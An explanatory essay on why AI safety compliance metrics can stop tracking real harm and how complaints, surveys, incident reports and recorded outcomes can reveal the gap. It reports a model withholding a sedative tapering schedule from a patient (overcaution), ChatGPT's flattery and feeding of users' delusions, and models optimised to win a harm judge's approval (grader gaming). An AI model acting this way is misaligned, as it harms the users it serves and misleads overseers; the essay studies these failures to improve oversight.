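# Using complaints, appeals, incident reports and later outcomes to detect when AI safety metrics stop tracking harm

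## What does it mean for a safety metric to stop tracking harm?

A safety metric is a number that the operator of an AI system uses to judge how safe the system is. Most operators get it by sampling what the system does and checking each item against a written policy. Social media companies estimate what share of the content people view breaks the rules, and chatbot developers run thousands of test prompts and count the acceptable answers. These numbers are quick and inexpensive to produce, and operators can compare them across releases. But they measure compliance with rules, which are a guess made in advance about what will hurt people. Once a system is in use, users complain, appeal against decisions, report incidents and answer surveys, and hospitals or courts record what happened to them. This evidence may show that people are being harmed even though the metric looks good.

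The *compliance metric* is the share of sampled outputs or decisions that satisfy the operator's written policy or test suite. *Harm* is damage to a person's health, safety, money, rights or wellbeing, whether or not the system broke any policy. *Divergence* occurs when the compliance metric holds steady while harm increases, or improves while harm does not decrease. For example, the score might stay at 99.8% as injuries increase. A *downstream signal* is evidence that arises after deployment, such as a complaint or a hospital record. Researchers who study tests call the attribute a score is meant to measure its construct. A score that no longer tracks that attribute has lost "construct validity", a term that *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies to an AI safety benchmark.

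Suppose a chatbot answers a million health questions a month and passes 99.8% of its developer's 10,000 test prompts. Two thousand of the month's questions come from people with chronic kidney disease who want something for pain. Half the time, the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can damage weak kidneys further, so it gives dangerous advice a thousand times a month. The score would be the same if it never gave this advice, because no test prompt mentions kidneys.

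Drawing the test prompts at random from real questions would help only a little. A sample of 10,000 would contain about twenty questions from kidney patients and ten bad answers, which would lower the score from 99.8% to 99.7%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test result should change our beliefs about harms this rare. Suppose the true rate is either one harmful answer in 1,000 or half that. A run of 520 prompts comes back clean 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower, so a clean run cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. By Kaur's formula, a tenfold cut takes about 4,600 clean prompts, compared with 458 for a harm that occurs once in 100 answers. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, concludes that existing benchmarks work well for common harms but badly for rare ones.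 These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble real use, so in the kidney case, where they don't, no number of prompts would be enough.

### Five causes of divergence

Operators need to know why a metric has diverged from harm, because different causes need different fixes. Sometimes the policy doesn't cover the harm. For example, a chatbot that refuses to tell a patient how to come off a sedative safely fully complies with a policy that only forbids dangerous statements. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested this with 60 clinical scenarios, scoring each answer separately for harm in what the model said and in what it left out. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures when people stop it suddenly, and no doctor who will prescribe more. Anthropic's model Claude Opus withheld a tapering schedule in all five graded answers, though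 it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription. When a psychiatrist appeared to be asking about a similar patient, it gave a schedule all five times.

The size of this effect is unsettled. Across five models, the average gap between the patient and doctor versions was 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when Claude Opus did the scoring, and 0.22 when an independent AI judge did. For Claude Opus's own responses, the gap was only 0.06 under the independent judge's scoring. Gringras also chose scenarios in which caution conflicts with clinical need, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Even so, a score that counts only harmful statements cannot detect harm caused by leaving information out.

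The kidney patients illustrate a different cause. The policy may well forbid dangerous medical advice, but the tests omit the situation in which the chatbot gives it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their designers had defined beforehand. In 68%, the model answers a single isolated message. Leaving out the conversation can matter a great deal. In a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, cited by Gringras, language models working alone identified medical conditions with 94.9% accuracy, but people who used them did no better than a control group without them.

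Even a test suite that covered every situation on launch day can stop tracking harm if the use or the population changes. Over a school year, teenagers may start talking about self-harm with a chatbot that its developer tested as a homework helper. The harm a system does depends on both its failure rate and its *exposure*, the number of uses in which harm could occur, but a test suite measures only the failure rate. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm, and that such prompts made up about 5 in 10,000 in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the remaining 2.2% by that share gives roughly one failure per 100,000 queries. If the share of self-harm conversations grew tenfold, failures would also grow tenfold, but the refusal rate would still be 97.8%.

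A metric can also stop tracking harm because developers optimise against it. A developer who trains a chatbot until an automated grader approves nearly every answer gets a chatbot that is, in part, good at getting the grader's approval. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when the authorities use it to steer the economy. Most people now know the law as the saying that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

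*Embedded Agency* (2019), drawing on a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the measure correlates only loosely with the goal, so a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players but misses better ones. In the extremal form, hard optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines the causal form as the case where the measure never influenced the goal, so changing the measure may not change the goal. In the adversarial form, other people game the measure.

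Once a measure stops tracking its goal, optimising it further may be merely useless for the goal, or it may be harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, and proves that which one applies depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very wide margin.

Optimising against a metric can make a system safer overall while making the metric a poorer guide to the harm that remains. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (November 2026), Lee, Moon and colleagues trained two small language models to score well with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Before training, Jev had confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that humans had labelled harmful, and had never confidently flagged a harmless one. The researchers used a second automated judge to track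 the harm that Jev missed. This missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though in four of them the decline was too small to rule out chance. It mostly fell more slowly than the harm Jev caught, so Jev missed a growing share of the harm that remained. When the researchers replaced the probability with a plain pass or fail, missed harm rose in both runs.

Finally, the measuring instrument can break. A new version of an automated grader may pass answers that the old one failed, which raises the score although the chatbot has not changed. Some instruments are faulty from the start. R-Judge is a benchmark that tests whether models can judge if an AI agent's recorded actions were safe, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of the models tested. In Gringras's study, a detailed clinical evaluation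 found harmful omissions in 551 answers, but the cheaper automated judge gave 477 of them a score of zero, meaning no harm. Two physicians who used the judge's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The fault was in the rules, so a more capable judge using them would have had the same problem. Checking an instrument need not be expensive. When Jev's maker released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their labelled items for 14 cents and found that the blind spot was still there.

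### Surrogate endpoints and the arrhythmia trial

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure stands in for strokes, and tumour shrinkage for survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

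The best-known failure concerns irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature beats run a higher risk of sudden death, so drugs that suppress the beats looked likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three of these drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989, they randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed to the active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown success on the measured target. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

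The lesson also has limits. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* links the deaths to heart muscle that was scarred and poorly supplied with blood, and objects that guidelines later ruled out the drug for people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no relevant data.

In the year of that preliminary report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set out what a valid surrogate requires. Anyone who knows a patient's surrogate readings up to a given moment must learn nothing more about the patient's risk from hearing which treatment the patient received. In symbols,

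λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the rate of the true outcome at time t, S is the history of the surrogate and x is the treatment. The surrogate must also have some bearing on the outcome, or the condition would be empty. A treatment violates the criterion when it reaches the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate, as the arrhythmia drugs did. The criterion also ties a surrogate to the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may serve for comparing two blood pressure drugs, Prentice notes, and is unlikely to serve for drugs that lower cholesterol.

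For a chatbot, the "treatment" is a new version of the model. A compliance metric is a valid surrogate for comparing two versions only if versions with equal scores always harm users at equal rates. Correlation between the metric and harm does not guarantee this. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows why with two straight lines of different slope, and the same argument applies to the toy case, with made-up numbers. Suppose each percentage point of failed tests goes with 10 harmed users per 100,000 under the old version and 40 under the new one. If the old version fails 0.4% of tests, it harms 4 users per 100,000; if the new one fails 0.2%, it harms 8. The new version scores better but harms users at twice the rate, even though failures and harm are perfectly correlated within each version.

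The slope can change for ordinary reasons. If a developer fixes only the failures that the tests cover, the slope gets steeper. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* also discusses a similar case, a trial of the drug finasteride in which fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer but a larger share of their cancers were aggressive. Hormone therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, as statins do, but it raised the number of cardiac events, whereas statins reduce it. A metric's good record with one intervention is therefore weak evidence that it will work for the next, and a compliance metric that tracked harm well for last year's model may not do so for its successor. The slope has to be estimated from data on the outcome itself, so Manyara and colleagues urge trial teams to consider collecting the outcome that matters alongside the surrogate.

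### The five downstream signals

An operator of an AI system can learn about real outcomes from five sources. The delays in the table are typical orders of magnitude and vary widely between industries.

| Signal | Who produces it | How soon it arrives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Users and people close to them | Hours to weeks | Harms that a person notices and blames on the system, including harms that no policy names |
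| Appeals | People who contest a decision about them | Days to months | Wrong decisions in individual cases |
| Incident reports | Staff, professionals, journalists, companies with a legal duty to report | Days to months | Serious events, often with some account of how they came about |
| Surveys | Users whom an operator or researcher questions | Weeks to months | Bad experiences that people would not report unasked |
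| Later outcomes | Hospitals, courts, banks and registries, in their routine records | Weeks to years | Damage that nobody noticed or connected with the system |

Complaints, appeals and incident reports are *volunteered* signals, which exist only because someone chose to file them. Their number depends on how many people were harmed and on the *reporting probability*, the chance that a harmed person files a report, which is often low. Surveys are *elicited* signals. The researcher chooses whom to ask, so surveys don't depend on who decides to write in, though people may still decline to answer or misremember. Later outcomes are *recorded* signals, which institutions collect for their own purposes whether or not anyone suspects the AI system. They must be interpreted carefully when people act on a system's predictions and so change the outcomes it predicted.

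A kidney patient who takes ibuprofen for a fortnight on a chatbot's advice may feel better and have nothing to complain about. A satisfaction survey would count that person as content, whereas a survey with questions about existing illnesses and the chatbot's recommendations could reveal the problem. A blood test some weeks later might show the loss of kidney function, but only an analyst able to match laboratory records with chatbot conversations could trace it to the advice.

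## What can complaints show when most harm goes unreported?

A complaint arrives only after somebody has used the system, come to harm and decided to write in. The number of reports an operator should expect is therefore a product:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability.

The harm rate is the share of uses that end in harm. Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions a month, 200 of them lead to kidney damage, and 5% of those patients complain. The developer should expect 1,000,000 × 0.0002 × 0.05 = 10 complaints a month, with some chance variation. If 20 arrive the next month, the harm rate may have doubled, the chatbot may have answered twice as many questions, or a newspaper article may have made patients twice as likely to complain. Any of these changes would raise the expected number of complaints to 20, so the developer can't tell from the count alone which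 one happened.

The developer can usually tell from usage logs whether exposure has grown. The reporting probability is harder to measure. Measuring it directly would require a list of everyone the system had harmed, and a developer with that list would have little need for complaints. Without the list, 100 reports could mean that 2,000 people were harmed and 5% reported it, or that 10,000 were harmed and 1% did.

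The formula also leaves out people who complain although the system did them no harm. If q is the chance that an unharmed user reports, the fuller version is

expected reports = exposure × [harm rate × reporting probability + (1 − harm rate) × q].

When harm is rare, even a tiny q can make a large share of complaints mistaken. If one unharmed user in 100,000 wrongly blames the chatbot for a kidney problem, that adds another 10 complaints a month, which is half the total.

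A raw count of reported incidents can rise while the rate of harm falls. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate that the relevant conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response from 2.4 million to 4 million. Entries therefore rose sixfold and bad responses 1.7-fold, while the share of conversations with a bad response fell from about 60% to 33%.

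These figures are rough because they extend one company's data to every chatbot and count bad responses rather than injuries. Allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put only 59% weight on the conclusion that exposure was growing while harm per conversation fell. The example still shows why an operator needs exposure figures to interpret a rising count, and why a rising total is a concern even when the rate is falling.

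### How much goes unreported

The best estimates of under-reporting come from medicine, where researchers can search patient records for harm and then check how much of it was reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the drug reactions that researchers found were never officially reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. One report therefore represents about 17 reactions at the median, but about 6 or 50 at the ends of that range. An operator who used the median to estimate total harm from reports could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

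The evidence is mixed on whether people reliably report the worst harms. In general medical practice, the studies that made the comparison put the unreported share at 95% for all adverse drug reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Reporting evidently depends on the institution and its procedures as well as on how badly the patient was hurt.

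Most of this evidence concerns health professionals. Ordinary users may report even less, and for Instagram the figure appears to be about 1%. Fraud victims are a closer comparison. Older Americans reported about $2.4 billion in fraud losses for 2024. According to Fox Business, in *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, the US Federal Trade Commission estimated the true total at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. By those estimates, real losses were 4 to 34 times the reported ones.

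Not knowing the reporting probability would matter little if it stayed constant. If 3% of harmed users complain every month, complaints per million uses will rise and fall in proportion to the harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on a constant reporting probability when they compare one year with the next. Older Americans' reported losses have risen fourfold since 2020, when the FTC recorded about $600 million. By the same reasoning, that rise is good evidence of growing fraud only if victims remained about as likely to report it.

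Publicity can change people's readiness to report harm, sometimes within weeks. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of adverse reactions that followed. The national monitoring centre received an average of 6 a month before any press coverage, about 26 during a run of newspaper stories, and 79 during four months in which the country's most-watched news programme covered the switch. The number then fell. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programme had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24. Reports of dizziness, which it had not mentioned, rose from 0.2 to 7 a month, though that increase was significant in only one of the two statistical tests.

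MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge largely to the *nocebo effect*, in which people feel worse because they expect to. If they are right, the television coverage raised the harm rate as well as the reporting probability, because some viewers developed real symptoms that the tablets did not cause. The report counts do not show how much of the increase came from new symptoms and how much from old ones that patients now had a reason to report. Official warnings can also increase reports. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* notes that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after the problem was highlighted in 2001, and suggests that such increases may reflect what doctors have learned to look for.

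New products attract attention too. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, a German study, compared volunteered reports with cases collected systematically in hospital emergency departments. The volunteered reports often concerned drugs that had just come on the market or had been in the news. Complaints about a chatbot will probably also jump in the first weeks after a new version launches, even if it is no worse than the old one.

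### Estimating reporting from duplicates

Reports sometimes contain enough information to estimate how readily people report problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, worked with New York City's parks department, which relies on residents to report fallen branches and other problems with street trees. A neighbourhood with few reports might have healthy trees or residents who seldom call. They distinguished these cases by looking at how often different people reported the same tree.

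The first report proves that the problem exists. From then on, the city can count how many more reports arrive before an inspector turns up. If residents report independently and at a steady rate, that rate is simply

reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time under observation.

Suppose the city learns of 100 fallen branches, inspects each one ten days after the first call, and receives 50 further calls before the inspections. The rate is 50 calls in 1,000 branch-days, or 0.05 calls per branch per day, so a branch lies on the ground for an average of 20 days before anyone calls. If an unreported branch disappears after 30 days, the chance that someone reports it in time is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 30), or 78%. If the city had received reports of 780 branches, it could infer that about 1,000 had fallen.

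The analyst has to start counting after the first report, because the data include only branches with at least one report, and counting that one would make residents look more responsive than they are. The analyst also cannot stop counting just before the second report, since the count would then always be zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is sound as long as the reporting rate affects when the count starts and ends only through the reports already received. The estimate therefore remains sound if the city sends inspectors sooner to trees that attract more calls.

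They applied the method to 223,416 requests made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. The gaps between small neighbourhoods were wider. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as residents of parts of Queens. Reporting was faster in denser, richer and better-educated areas. It was also 5.8% faster for each standard deviation increase in the share of white residents, and about 4% slower for each standard deviation increase in the share of Black residents. These characteristics overlap, so the figures don't show which matters. Neighbourhoods with more reported problems per tree were, if anything, slightly slower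 to report, so a city that used the number of reports to measure need would have misdirected its inspectors.

Tropical Storm Isaias brought down trees across New York at a known time on 4 August 2020, so Liu and colleagues could compare their predicted reporting delays with the real ones. When they sorted the resulting incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' average predicted and real delays was 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method can therefore identify the kinds of problem that go unreported longest, but it predicts little about any particular tree. The fitted model also treats about two-thirds of the incidents as unable to receive a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests, so the estimates depend heavily on the remaining third.

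For AI systems, the method suits harms that several people can witness independently. Thousands may see a violent video in a social media feed, for example, and the platform can tell which reports concern the same post. A chatbot's answer to a kidney patient usually has only one witness. Liu and colleagues exclude private incidents such as food poisoning for a related reason, which is that the people who might report them tend to talk to each other. They do suggest using the method for software bugs, and a developer could treat a recurring fault in a model as the incident. The duplicate reports would then show how quickly users report a fault, but not what share of harmed users complain, because a fault that reaches more people attracts more reports even if each person is no more likely to complain.

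Reporting rates from one setting may not carry over to another. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) corrected for under-reporting with a different method, based on the similarity of neighbouring areas. Like Liu and colleagues, they found more reporting where more residents were white. But they found more reporting where more households owned their homes, whereas Liu and colleagues found more where more people rented.

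Where no duplicates exist, an analyst may still be able to set a limit on how much reporting differs between groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) defines a group's report-to-incidence ratio as its reports, including mistaken ones, divided by its true cases of harm. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users but 17.5% of the people who report, which is 1.75 times its share of users. If its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its members must suffer harm at a rate at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This calculation needs no estimate of how much harm goes unreported overall, but it depends heavily on the limit of 1.25. In New York, Manhattan's reporting rate was about 1.55 times the average for the boroughs. With a limit of 1.55, the harm rate of the group in the example could be as low as 1.13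 times the average.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators often have thousands of reports about a medicine and no reliable count of the people who took it. They get round this by comparing shares of reports. The *proportional reporting ratio* asks whether one kind of complaint takes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about the others. Here is an invented example for a chatbot:

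| | Medication errors | Other complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Other versions | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

Medication errors account for 30 of the 300 complaints about the new version, or 10%, and for 50 of the 2,000 about the other versions, or 2.5%. The ratio is 10% ÷ 2.5% = 4. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual conditions for following up such a result: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how poorly chance explains the difference) of at least 4. Chi-squared here is about 41, so the result easily meets all three conditions.

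Exposure doesn't change the ratio. If twice as many people use the new version, it should receive twice as many complaints of every kind, and the 10% stays the same. The same is true of anything else that multiplies all of a version's complaints by the same factor, such as a more prominent "report" button or curiosity about a launch. The ratio is therefore a useful complement to raw counts, which are least reliable just after a release.

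But the ratio does not show how often medication errors happen, or even whether they have become more common. Suppose the new version would draw 1,200 complaints, including 30 about medication errors and 900 about a billing fault. Medication errors would make up 2.5% of complaints, and the ratio would be 1. If the developer fixes the billing fault, medication errors make up 10% of the remaining 300 complaints and the ratio rises to 4, even though the chatbot's medical advice hasn't changed. Conversely, if a new version is four times worse in every respect, the shares don't change and the ratio stays at 1.

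A chatbot developer, unlike most drug regulators, knows how much each version is used and can check for this. Suppose complaints about medication errors run at 30 per million conversations on the new version and 10 per million on the others, a ratio of 3. Complaints of all kinds run at 300 per million on the new version and 400 per million on the others, a ratio of 0.75. The proportional reporting ratio is the first ratio divided by the second, 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4. If total complaints fell because users became less inclined to complain about anything, 4 is the better estimate of the change in harm, because it corrects for the drop in reporting. If they fell because the new version is better at everything else, 3 is the better estimate.

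Publicity about a specific harm still distorts the ratio. If a newspaper reports that the new version gives wrong doses, complaints about doses will rise faster than others. Cutroneo and colleagues call this *notoriety bias* and note that it can spread to related products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown also rose for other drugs in its class. Cutroneo and colleagues also describe *masking*, in which many reports about one well-known problem hide another, so a low ratio does not prove safety. If an older version of the chatbot had been notorious for medication errors, and 200 of the 2,000 comparison complaints had been about those errors instead of 50, the ratio for the new version would have been 1.

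A high ratio also doesn't prove that the product caused the harm. People sometimes take the wrong dose of a medicine for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. Cutroneo and colleagues treat the calculation as a first screening step, after which a specialist should read the individual reports to see whether the timing and details fit. They think it works best for rare events that drugs often cause, and less well for common ones such as heart disease, which need to be studied with health records. They also advise against using it to rank drugs by safety. Comparisons with proper studies of risk support this advice, because the two kinds of estimate are moderately correlated at best. In the chatbot example, a ratio of 4 is a good reason to read the 30 complaints and the conversations behind them, but it doesn't show that the new version is four times as dangerous.

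### Aggregated individual reporting

All these calculations need a collection of reports about one identifiable system, but for most AI products the public has nowhere to send such reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for collecting and using them. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and acts when certain patterns appear. In one example, a hospital collects clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up appointments. If the comments show that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital tells the supplier and warns its staff.

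Many complaint systems collect individual reports but don't analyze them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came out of reading those complaints together, although academics who did so found worrying trends. By contrast, analysts at the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a given vaccine. But doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination from individual cases, and only a later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the risk fell mainly on younger men. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

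The paper's main claim for individual reports is that they reveal "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody thought to test for. This is plausible because users bring their own jobs, illnesses and cultural knowledge to a system. Earlier studies of people who audited algorithms during ordinary use found clusters of previously unknown problems, and users publicly objected to ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025 before OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. The 2025 version said that individual reporting "can identify" new insights about safety, while the 2026 revision says that it "identifies" them. The earlier wording fits the evidence better, because no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI and nobody knows how often one would find a failure before the developer's own tests did.

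Discovering a new kind of failure requires less from the data than measuring harm does. A single credible report is enough to start an investigation, even if nobody knows the reporting probability. But a failure can still go entirely unreported. If a fault harms 20 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 36% chance that nobody does. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to 82%.

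Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that developers can instead detect problems by watching social media. In the flattery episode, likes and reposts were a crude form of aggregation, showing that many people had met the same problem and agreed that it was one. But that problem was unusually likely to go viral because it affected almost everyone and users could easily produce a funny or alarming screenshot. A fault that gives bad advice to a few kidney patients affects far fewer people and is harder to show in a striking screenshot. Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to be feeding. National magazines picked up the stories, but OpenAI responded much less decisively than it had to the flattery. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that this was partly because readers saw a series of personal stories instead of evidence of a pattern, though they acknowledge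 that the problem was also harder to fix than the flattery, which a rollback could cure.

Posts also don't show how much a system is used overall. When some of the same researchers analysed the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, they found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. But without usage data, the researchers could not say how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the increase.

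A formal reporting scheme solves this problem only if its administrator can see the usage data. A developer that runs its own scheme knows how many people used each version and can withdraw a faulty one, but it can also withhold its findings. A regulator or charity can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but usually lacks exposure figures. Unless the developer publishes them, an outside body must rely on comparisons such as the proportional reporting ratio, which can show which complaints are disproportionately common but not how many people have been harmed.

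## Do users' experiences contradict the safety figures of recommender systems?

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which posts, videos or accounts to show each user of a service such as Instagram or YouTube. The companies that run these systems know how often people view each item, so their main safety figure, *prevalence*, already accounts for exposure. Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that went to content that breaks the company's rules. If 10,000 views on Instagram include five views of posts that break its bullying rules, the prevalence of bullying is 0.05%. YouTube's similar figure, the "violative view rate", appears in Google's *Transparency Report*.

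Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, has presented prevalence as a measure of safety itself. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), it called prevalence the most important metric and "the most complete picture" of its progress. In its *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022), it recommended prevalence to anyone who asks "How safe is the platform?" Yet about half of the Instagram users in an internal 2021 survey said they had had at least one bad experience in the past week. A former employee's disclosures and several lawsuits have since made the survey public, so outsiders can compare prevalence figures with users' reported experiences more closely for Instagram than for most platforms.

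### How Meta calculates prevalence

Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views rather than posts and having reviewers decide whether the content broke the rules. A post that a million people saw is therefore a million times as likely to be sampled as one that a single person saw.

Violations are so rare that small samples give unstable estimates. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about five violations, but chance could easily produce two or nine, so the estimate might be 0.02% one quarter and 0.09% the next without any real change. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. Analysts use a machine-learning model to find views of content that probably breaks the rules, and sample those more heavily. If they sample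 suspicious views at ten times the normal rate, they give each one a tenth of the normal weight, which keeps the estimate correct on average. A language model then labels the sample, using instructions that policy experts have reviewed.

Meta published its first prevalence figures for bullying in late 2021. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, by Meta executives Davis and Bhattacharyya, put them at 5 to 6 views per 10,000 on Instagram and 14 to 15 on Facebook. A year later, Meta reported 4 to 5 on Instagram. The figures cover only bullying that reviewers can recognise without further information, such as a report from the person targeted, so they can be too high or too low. Meta's rules forbid sexual insults whatever the intent, so a crude joke between friends counts as a violation. A photo of a classmate's front door, posted to frighten her, would not count because it would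 look harmless to a reviewer. Meta's current *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still leaves out bullying that takes a deeper understanding of context to recognise.

Outside experts have checked how well Meta measures violations of its rules. According to Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an advisory group found prevalence a reasonable way to measure violations and urged the company to give users more say in developing its policies. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes how the accounting firm EY later examined whether the company had calculated its figures for late 2021 accurately.

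The figure can also change because reviewers label samples differently. In late 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. If that is right, users saw about as much nudity as before, and the earlier figures were probably too low. Meta also plans to use AI in measuring prevalence, starting with its next reports. Unless it labels some of the same samples by both methods, outsiders won't be able to separate the effect of the new method from a real change.

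### What Instagram's users said

While Meta was publishing prevalence figures, its researchers were also asking Facebook and Instagram users about their experiences through the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS). Respondents said whether they had encountered a problem such as nudity, bullying or false information in the last seven days, more than seven days ago, or never. The middle option was meant to reduce over-reporting, because people who had a bad experience a month ago might otherwise say it happened this week. The survey also asked whether respondents had heard of other people having the problem and, if they had experienced it themselves, how bad it was.

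In a description of its TRIPS survey, published by Senator Blumenthal's office in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Meta acknowledges that users' ideas of harm differ from its policy classifications. It recommends using the survey to check whether people notice an improvement when the company tries to reduce harm. Prevalence can't provide that check because it leaves out hostility in posts that Meta's rules allow.

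The documents came from Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's user protection work from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter and her friends had repeatedly received sexual advances and harassment on the platform. His team developed a list of problems called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF, and Instagram surveyed about 238,000 users on these problems in summer 2021.

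A slide deck by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, explains how the survey worked. Each respondent answered questions about five problems, drawn at random from a list of 22. Anyone who had experienced at least one of the five in the past week then answered more questions about a single problem, such as where on Instagram it happened and what they did about it. Overall, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five problems. The share was 54.1% among 13- to 15-year-olds, 57.3% among 16- and 17-year-olds, and 31.2% among people aged 45 or over.

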